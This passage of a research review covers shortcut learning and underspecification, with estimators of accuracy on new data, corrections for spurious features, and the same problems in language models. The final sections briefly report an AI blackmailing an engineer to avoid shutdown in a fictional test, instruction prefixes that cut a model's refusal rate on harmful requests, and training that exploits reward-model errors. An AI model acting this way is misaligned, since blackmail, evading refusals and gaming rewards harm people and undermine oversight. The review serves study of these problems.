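| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

The paper also gives a figure of 0.87 for TriviaQA, which would not change the order. Choosing a model by its score on NaturalQuestions is hardly better than choosing at random, while choosing by the ordinary in-distribution test works much better. That comparison may overstate how well the in-distribution test works, since the measure of shortcut reliance uses the same questions.

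Even a good overall correlation can mislead when it is used to pick the best model. Štefánik and colleagues found that the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts.

One reason is that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore use a shortcut to score well on both the original test and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues similarly warn that external COVID-19 X-rays may contain the same undesirable cues as the training images. But shared shortcuts don't fully explain the results, because TriviaQA was also the best test for ranking the models.

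A stress test avoids this problem by deliberately removing a particular shortcut. But its result may not hold for other shortcuts. In the seed experiments, a network's performance on one kind of change was usually a poor guide to its performance on another.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled cases from the new site are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use them to estimate a single model's accuracy. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

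1. Run the model on labelled home cases and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of home cases with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new site. The share below the same threshold is the forecast error rate.

If a model is wrong for 5% of patients at its home hospital, the confidence threshold is set so that 5% of its answers there fall below it. If 12% of its answers at the new hospital fall below the same threshold, the forecast accuracy is 88%.

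Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a set of models instead. Miller and colleagues needed labelled cases from the new site to find the line relating accuracy at home to accuracy elsewhere. Baek and colleagues found that the share of cases on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and nobody needs labels to measure that. The method works as follows:

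1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled home cases.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree at home and how often they agree at the new site.
3. Apply the probit transform to both agreement rates and fit a straight line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and offset to convert each network's home accuracy into a forecast.

A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others, and needs at least three networks. These networks can be versions of one network saved at different points in training. In that case, the average error was 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

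The table shows the average error of each forecast in percentage points. The simplest method, in the last column, treats the rate at which networks disagree as their error rate.

| New data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Agreement line, refined | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
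| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife, other cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17, other hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

These forecasts of how far accuracy will fall are useful for the first three datasets. Users can also check whether to trust a forecast by looking at how well the agreement line fits. The line fit poorly on the wildlife and tissue images, so users would have had reason to distrust those forecasts before anyone had labelled a new case.

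Garg and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two copies of a model, trained with different random seeds, could predict the model's accuracy. The predictions were off by an average of about 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Thresholded confidence did much better in the same experiments, with average errors of less than six points on most datasets. It was less reliable when the new images showed types of a class that were not in the training data, such as new breeds of dog. On four such datasets, the average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

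### Why no estimator works at every site

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled cases without assumptions about how the site differs from the population the model was trained on. Even complete knowledge of that population and unlimited unlabelled cases from the new site aren't enough, because they don't show how the inputs relate to the right answers there.

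Two versions of the new hospital show why. In both, as before, half the patients have pneumonia, and the ward marker and the lung sign make independent errors.

| | The marker has failed | The lung sign has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Marker right | 50% | 90% |
| Lung sign right | 90% | 50% |
| The two features agree | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a model that follows the marker | 50% | 90% |

Every combination of the two features is equally common at both hospitals, so their unlabelled images look the same. Any estimator that relies on those images must give both hospitals the same forecast, which will be wrong by at least 20 points for one of them.

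Garg and colleagues' example uses two standard assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but an image with a given appearance is as likely to show disease as before. Under label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but images of diseased patients look the same as before. The same unlabelled data can fit either assumption, but the model's accuracy differs between them, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

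These estimates can still be correct when a classifier uses a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses a core feature, which always points to the right answer, and a spurious feature, which is sometimes wrong. They proved that thresholded confidence gives the correct accuracy however much the reliability of the spurious feature changes. The classifier's errors and its least confident answers all come from cases where the two features conflict, so both increase in proportion when conflicts become more common.

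The result depends on the core feature always being right. In the original two-hospital example, the lung sign is right for 90% of patients, and the features conflict for 14% of home patients and 50% of those at the new hospital. Suppose a classifier follows the marker but is less confident when the features conflict. It is wrong for 5% of home patients, so the threshold must be set so that 5 out of every 14 conflicts count as errors. At the new hospital, the method would predict an error rate of about 18%, or 82% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 50%. The method accounts for the greater number of conflicts, but it can't detect that the marker is now wrong in 90% of them.

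Agreement can also give false reassurance. For *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several image datasets in which one group was much more common than another. In some, the common group contained a spurious correlation, such as cats indoors and dogs outdoors. They tested the models on equal numbers of images from each group.

Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but it was consistently too high when there was one, so a forecast based on it would overestimate accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same spurious feature and therefore made the same mistakes. Two models that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 58% of the questions if their errors are independent, and on all of them if their errors are identical. The agreement rates in these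 datasets followed a curve, so checking for a straight line might have exposed the problem.

### Has anyone recorded a forecast and then checked it?

None of these studies named a shortcut, recorded a forecast of how much it would reduce accuracy at a particular site, and then checked the forecast there. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues came closest in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024). They used only the original hospital's data to estimate external performance, then compared the estimates with results on real external datasets.

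They first train a model in the usual way. Then they train another on the same images after randomly shuffling the pixels within each one. Shuffling destroys every shape in an X-ray but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. If the second model still beats chance, the researchers attribute its success to differences in how hospitals or departments record images. They subtract the excess from the first model's score:

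forecast AUC = home AUC − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

For X-rays from a Boston hospital, the home AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63, which gives a forecast of about 0.72. The researchers applied the same idea to sound recordings, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and medical notes. The table shows six of their 11 comparisons.

| Training data | Home AUC | Forecast AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
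| Boston X-rays, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford X-rays, tested at the NIH | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The forecast was more accurate than the home score in eight of the 11 comparisons. Its average error was about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the home score. The worst forecast, for the ECGs, was 0.18 too low and might have led a hospital to reject a model that was better than predicted.

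The home scores were so optimistic, however, that they were easy to beat as predictions. The external AUCs all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so someone who guessed 0.70 every time would have been off by about 0.06 on average. That guess benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from expecting mediocre results everywhere. The researchers also already had the external datasets, so these were not prospective predictions.

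Ong Ly and colleagues tested the models trained on shuffled images on shuffled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, so what the models had learned was of little use elsewhere, even though the mix of light and dark in an X-ray could contain real signs of disease (fluid in the chest, for example, makes part of the image whiter). But the method does not identify the feature responsible, and it could miss a shortcut that depends on shape or position, such as the wording of a ward label, because shuffling the pixels destroys that too.

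## Does removing the supposed cause prevent the failure?

Researchers can also test a supposed cause of a failure by removing it. If a classifier fails at a new hospital because it relies on a ward marker, a version that ignores the marker should do better there. Such corrections usually work on datasets built around one known shortcut, but the results are much less clear on data from real sites.

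### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on pictures of land or water. The shortcut is the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Of the 240 exceptions, only 56 show a water bird on land.

The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A network that relies on the background still scores well on average, so researchers measure worst-group accuracy.

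Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The 56 water birds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so they have little influence on that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the largest of the four groups' average losses. It works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw a training image and calculate the network's loss on it.
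3. Raise the weight of that image's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the image, in proportion to the group's weight.

Developers have to label the background of every training image, so they need to suspect the shortcut beforehand. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images.

| Training settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
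|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found in a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With standard settings, both methods classified every training image correctly, even in the smallest group. The largest group loss was therefore close to zero, and group DRO had little to improve. With these settings, it did not help at all on celebrity photographs. It worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting the training images perfectly. With the best settings, average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

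### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried a much smaller change. A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract into an answer. Their method replaces only this layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the others fixed.
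3. Select equal numbers of held-out images from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the resulting weights. The table shows accuracy before and after the change on four datasets. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
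|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic online comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Retraining only the last layer did about as well on Waterbirds as group DRO, which retrains the whole network. The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise the birds. The original last layer had therefore given too much weight to the background.

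Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds well once the background was removed. However, a network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from these images which background goes with which bird, yet its worst-group accuracy (last row) was about the same as that of the network trained on the usual 95% mixture. Unfamiliar backgrounds alone may confuse a network, so a low worst-group score does not by itself prove that the network learned the shortcut.

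These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on joined pictures like those in which Shah and colleagues' networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every example in the worst mismatched group. A new last layer could still classify the second picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of cases, the new layer classified all three kinds of picture almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

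The average accuracies help separate shortcut learning from underspecification. On Waterbirds, reducing the network's reliance on the background lowered average accuracy by about four points. This suggests a structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. On MNLI, the worst group gained almost nine points while the average fell by less than one, so there may have been many models with nearly equal scores. Fitting the new layer to a small sample could explain part of either drop.

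In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Which layers produce the shortcut

The repair may be incomplete partly because earlier layers also contribute to the shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean images, where the background was unrelated to the bird, and others on skewed images, where the background matched the bird in over 99% of cases. They then measured errors on clean test images.

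For one standard network on Waterbirds, training every block on skewed images raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%.

| Blocks trained on clean images | Share of the added errors that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Last layer only | 33% |
| Last two blocks | 5% |
| All except the last layer | Less than 1% |

Across four kinds of network and three datasets, training only the last layer on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the damage. This fits the success of last-layer retraining, although here the last layer was trained alongside the others instead of afterwards. But training the last layer on skewed images did almost no harm if the earlier blocks were trained on clean ones. Training either part on clean images prevents most of the failure, so calling one layer the cause would be misleading.

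According to Tsoy and Konstantinov, earlier blocks mainly encode the spurious feature, and later blocks mainly lose the core feature. They used measurements of both processes to predict which changes to a block's training would help. They changed the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or the penalty on large weights, or froze every block except one.

The statistical model explained 36% of the variation in success for raising the learning rate, 54% for lowering it, 32% for freezing blocks, and only 5% to 7% for changing the penalty. These figures measure how well the model fits the experiments used to build it, not how well it would do on a new dataset. The measurements also require clean training images, which a developer could simply train on instead.

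### Repairing a model without naming the cause

A correction can succeed even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, introduced a method called MARLA that uses only a trained model's mistakes:

1. Run the model on labelled examples held back from its training, and note how much probability it gives to wrong answers.
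2. Give more weight to examples where this probability is high.
3. Find the few directions in which the last layer's inputs vary most among the weighted examples.
4. Learn a correction to the model's output that uses only these directions.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% without any background labels, but only to 82.0% when the researchers let the correction use every direction. On Stanford's chest X-rays, the restricted correction raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a feature that the network never encoded. Its success is therefore further evidence that the network had encoded the core feature, but it doesn't identify the spurious one.

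One weakness in the Waterbirds evidence is that land birds are much more common than water birds, so a correction that favours water birds on land changes the balance of species as well as backgrounds. In the same comparisons, retraining the last layer with only the species balanced raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 76.3%. Species balance therefore explains some of the improvement from the correction, but probably not most of it.

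Corrections that rely on known groups can fail if developers leave one out. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any set of groups includes at least one for which, if it is omitted, either group DRO does no better than ordinary training on the remaining groups, or it can return a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

The researchers saw a similar problem in heart patients' records. When they knew only the patients' ages while choosing settings, eight of 14 rival methods scored below 60% on the worst-performing group, compared with 91% for ordinary training. When they could choose settings using every group, five of those eight scored between 86% and 89%.

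### Three readings of a failed correction

If developers hide the ward marker, retrain the classifier and find that it still does badly at the new hospital, there are at least three possible reasons.

| Reading | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis was wrong | The original model hardly used the marker | Switch the marker on images and see whether the original model's answers change |
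| Another shortcut took over | The new model follows something else, such as image brightness | Alter the other feature and see whether the new model's answers change |
| The test did not involve the diagnosed cause | The marker is as reliable in the test data as in training | Count how often the marker agrees with the diagnosis in both |

The second case is easy to mistake for the first. If brightness gives the right answer for 93% of patients at the original hospital and 50% at the new one, a classifier that switches from the marker to brightness will still score 50% at the new hospital. The developers were right about the marker, but removing it did not improve the score there. Scimeca and colleagues saw such a switch in their networks, which came to rely on scale when colour no longer predicted the class.

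Before choosing among these readings, the developers should check that the correction worked. Group DRO with standard settings left the celebrity-photograph model's worst-group accuracy unchanged, but better settings raised it by more than 40 points. The first result was therefore better evidence about the training settings than about the diagnosis.

### When ordinary training does just as well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods, including group DRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several "domains", such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the networks had to classify images from a domain they had not seen. No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

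The result depends on how researchers choose a method's settings, and the table compares three ways of choosing them. On the coloured digits, the special method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to find features that work the same way in every training domain.

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All datasets: ordinary | All datasets: best special method |
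|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

IRM was clearly better on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the domain where colour misleads. They include this comparison for reference but do not consider it a valid benchmark, because developers would not normally have such data.

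For the other six datasets, the third reading is the most plausible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a new domain in these datasets changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. No one had shown that a particular shortcut caused the errors, and the later audit by Salaudeen and colleagues found that shortcuts still work in most such tests. Group DRO's groups were also whole domains here, so it could not directly single out cases like a water bird on land. The study is strong evidence against expecting a general-purpose correction to help at an unknown site, but weak evidence about whether blocking a diagnosed shortcut works.

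### Benchmarks that disagree

Methods can rank differently even across benchmarks built to test spurious correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. Even on Waterbirds, a different method came first in their own experiments.

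They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different correction methods get different scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do.

A collection that tests reliance on ImageNet backgrounds failed all three. MNLI met the first two but not the third.

Bell and colleagues decide which benchmarks are similar by measuring how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the ordinary way and another in which small groups count for more, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the right answers in the worst group. Their statistic, K, is the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's. It is 2.39 for the celebrity photographs and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Spurious correlation is therefore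 probably not the main difficulty in NICO++, and a method that does badly there could still be good at removing shortcuts.

However, a low K does not show that a shortcut diagnosis was wrong, because K is low whenever giving small groups more weight fails to help. Dismissing every benchmark with a low K would discard the cases in which that correction failed. Dismissing MNLI for its K of −0.15 would also be risky, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 66.4% to 77.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Bell and colleagues report nearly the same values of K when they use group DRO for the second model. The two results are compatible because K depends on probabilities instead of the number of right answers.

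Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In six of eight trials, the method chosen this way beat the one with the best overall average. The largest gain was 2.2 points, the largest loss was 3.6, and the average was a gain of about a third of a point.

### Fairness corrections at a second hospital

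The medical evidence involves real moves from one site to another. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each model was trained to detect one of three conditions or to identify clear X-rays. They measured how much more often a model missed illness in one group of patients than in another, grouping patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

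In Boston, ordinary models trained to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Corrections such as group DRO closed this gap with little change in AUC.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere, for 16 combinations of task and patient group. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race combined). Overall AUC, however, carried over well in every case.

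*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives an example. A model trained at Stanford wrongly declared men and women healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate of this error was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them.

The original diagnosis may still be right. In Boston, models that encoded more information about a patient's age or race tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they used it as a shortcut. Equal error rates at one hospital can result from several influences that happen to balance there, and a new scanner or patient population may upset that balance. Yang and colleagues also found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Removing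 this information may therefore work better than adjusting a model until its error rates match, because only removal directly targets the supposed cause.

### Corrections when exceptions are rare

Most of the successful corrections relied on many examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. They left that correlation in the data they used to choose settings.

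Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. Take a training image and generate a slightly altered version that changes the model's answer.
2. Ask an expert whether the right answer has changed too.
3. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
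4. Retrain the model, and repeat if necessary.

If altering only the background makes the model call a land bird a water bird, the expert will say it is still a land bird. The altered image then becomes one of the missing exceptions. Unlike the other four methods, this one can work even if the original data contain no exceptions, but it requires an expert who can recognise the core feature and an image generator that alters something the expert can see.

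Delzer and Bender found that the other methods' need for group labels was a serious obstacle. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and an automated tool that groups images by their heat maps worked poorly when features were complex or exceptions were very rare.

Choosing settings was unreliable for the same reason. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays and the ward marker is wrong on ten of them. If the developers set aside a fifth of the images for choosing settings, that fifth should contain about two of the ten exceptions. One more right answer would raise measured accuracy on the exceptions by 50 percentage points, so the developers could easily choose the wrong correction.

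## Do the two explanations carry over to language models?

Researchers developed both explanations for classifiers, which have one fixed task and a training set that researchers can inspect. A modern language model learns from a vast amount of text, goes through several more rounds of training, and then performs tasks that nobody specified in advance. It can still rely on an unreliable feature, and its training can still leave its behaviour on unfamiliar data undetermined. But both problems are harder to demonstrate, because researchers first have to decide which data count as familiar to the model.

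### What counts as in-distribution?

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage has its own data.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What an in-distribution test would be |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Vast quantities of text, by predicting the next word | Predicting unseen text from the same sources |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Conversations that show the desired behaviour | New conversations of the same kind |
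| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, which a reward scores | New prompts from the same collection, with the same reward |

In the last stage, there isn't even a fixed population of answers, because the model's answers change as it learns.

A prompt can resemble the data from one stage of a model's training but not another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about AI systems that behave badly, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The blackmail test was therefore out-of-distribution for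 the safety training but arguably not for the pretraining.

Published tests can also end up in later training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included that description.

Open-ended work is also hard to score, because a summary or a piece of advice has no single right answer. Developers often use another trained model to judge it, and that model may rely on shortcuts of its own.

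### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use a question's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, as a clue to its topic. "Where is Paris located?" has the same pattern as the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and in one of their examples a model answers "France" to both.

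They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works, giving each subject area its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts using either the pattern from training or another area's pattern. The table shows how often the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered correctly.

| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from its own area | Pattern from another area |
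|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the same answers when antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence, so its answers depended little on that meaning. However, it did badly with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough. When the pattern came from another area, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 51 points and the largest lost 54.

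The experiment's design caused part of this loss. Shaib and colleagues wrote every statement as a neutral association between two names to avoid giving away the subject. A sentence that associates a person with something doesn't specify whether it is about their birthplace, religion or occupation. The pattern was one of the few clues available, so a model that used it had no better one to use instead.

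The researchers also tested finished models on prompts from a public fine-tuning collection. They did not know which prompts a model had been trained on, so they treated a prompt as familiar if the model answered it correctly and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words in the prompts with synonyms. On a task of judging the mood of short messages, GPT-4o correctly answered 69% of the altered familiar prompts and 36% of the altered unfamiliar ones. For OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 85% and 48%.

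This way of sorting prompts is almost as circular as some shortcut explanations. A near copy of a prompt will probably succeed or fail as the original did. Any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap, whether or not it associates sentence patterns with subjects. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what those models were trained on.

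The cause is similarly unclear in their safety experiment. OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each request. When they reworded that instruction with synonyms, keeping its grammatical pattern, the refusal rate fell only to 35.7%. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the particular words or the task they described. An instruction from a set of mathematics exercises raised the rate to 48.1%.

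### Confident answers about strangers

A fact about the world can also act as a shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of surnames ending in "kov", which often belong to people born in Russia. A model that has no other information about someone with such a name can still state a birthplace confidently.

To control how strongly surnames were associated with attributes, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a university and an employer. The surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. They trained small language models on half of these people and kept the rest for testing.

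They then tried several ways of detecting made-up answers. Some measure how uncertain the model is about its words, and one, a linear probe, looks for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activity. Several methods worked well when ρ was zero, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ increased, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

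A simplified calculation shows why low confidence does not reliably flag strangers, meaning people absent from the training data. Suppose the label is +1 for 99% of people with a certain type of surname and −1 for the rest. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a model that has learned the pattern will score a stranger with that type of surname near 0.98. If surnames carry no information, the average label and the stranger's score are both zero. A detector that flags scores below 0.5 will catch the second stranger but not the first. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens for a class of models that memorise their training data and still generalise well. The detector would work on a model that only memorised, but such a model would have learned no general patterns.

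If ρ is 0.9 and new people follow the same pattern, guessing from the surname will be right for at least 90% of them, so the surname is not spurious in the sense of failing on new data. The objection is that the model presents a guess as knowledge and will be confidently wrong about the exceptions. This is closer to the sense Bell and Wang found in papers that call a correlation spurious because relying on it causes harm.

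Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues tested real models, including GPT-5, by measuring how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was high, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment because the researchers did not vary the overlap themselves, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways too.

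### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

The clearest early evidence of underspecification in language-model training concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to produce better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If it gives the two answers rewards r₁ and r₂, then

probability that people prefer the second answer = σ(r₂ − r₁)

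where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 100 to every reward for a given prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data cannot determine the rewards' overall level. This causes no trouble when a single model ranks answers to the same prompt, but it does when developers combine several models' rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved that problem by adding a small penalty that pulls each pair's rewards towards zero.

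They found a form of underspecification that is harder to address. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, predicted held-out preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

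The reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of several new answers. Given 16 candidates for the same prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between equally good answers. But the answer one model chose also got a significantly lower reward from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same seed.

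Choosing the answer with the highest reward tends to favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that an answer's quality and the model's error in judging it are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest-reward answer out of 16 will have an average reward of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. A second reward model with independent errors would give that answer 1.25 on average. If half the variance of the second model's errors came from a source it shared with the first, it would also overrate the answer, giving it about 1.9 on average.

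Training a language model to earn high rewards moves its answers towards the reward model's errors, whereas a hospital's new scanner is unrelated to a classifier's weaknesses. Miller and colleagues had warned that accuracy on ordinary test data may stop predicting performance on other data when the shift depends on what the model has learned. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as this training went on, especially when it did little to keep the language model close to its starting point.

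In the summary task, the answer chosen by a single large reward model beat the original language model's answer 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the answers, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

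Averaging the five models' rewards could not remove mistakes that all five made. After training with the averaged reward, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

The shortcut explanation fits the long summaries fairly well. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, so length was a weak clue to their preferences, and training exaggerated it. The explanation fits the lists less well, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have been responding to something that lists usually have, but the frequency of lists in the data did not indicate a problem.

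These models are small and old by current standards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on artificial documents about a "model spec", which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models then given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents described.

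The fine-tuning examples therefore did not determine the models' values by themselves. But developers choose the documents, unlike a random seed, and the documents' content indicates which way a model's behaviour will move. Developers can use this kind of underspecification to steer the model, though it is also a reason to distrust a single test.

### Training against the test

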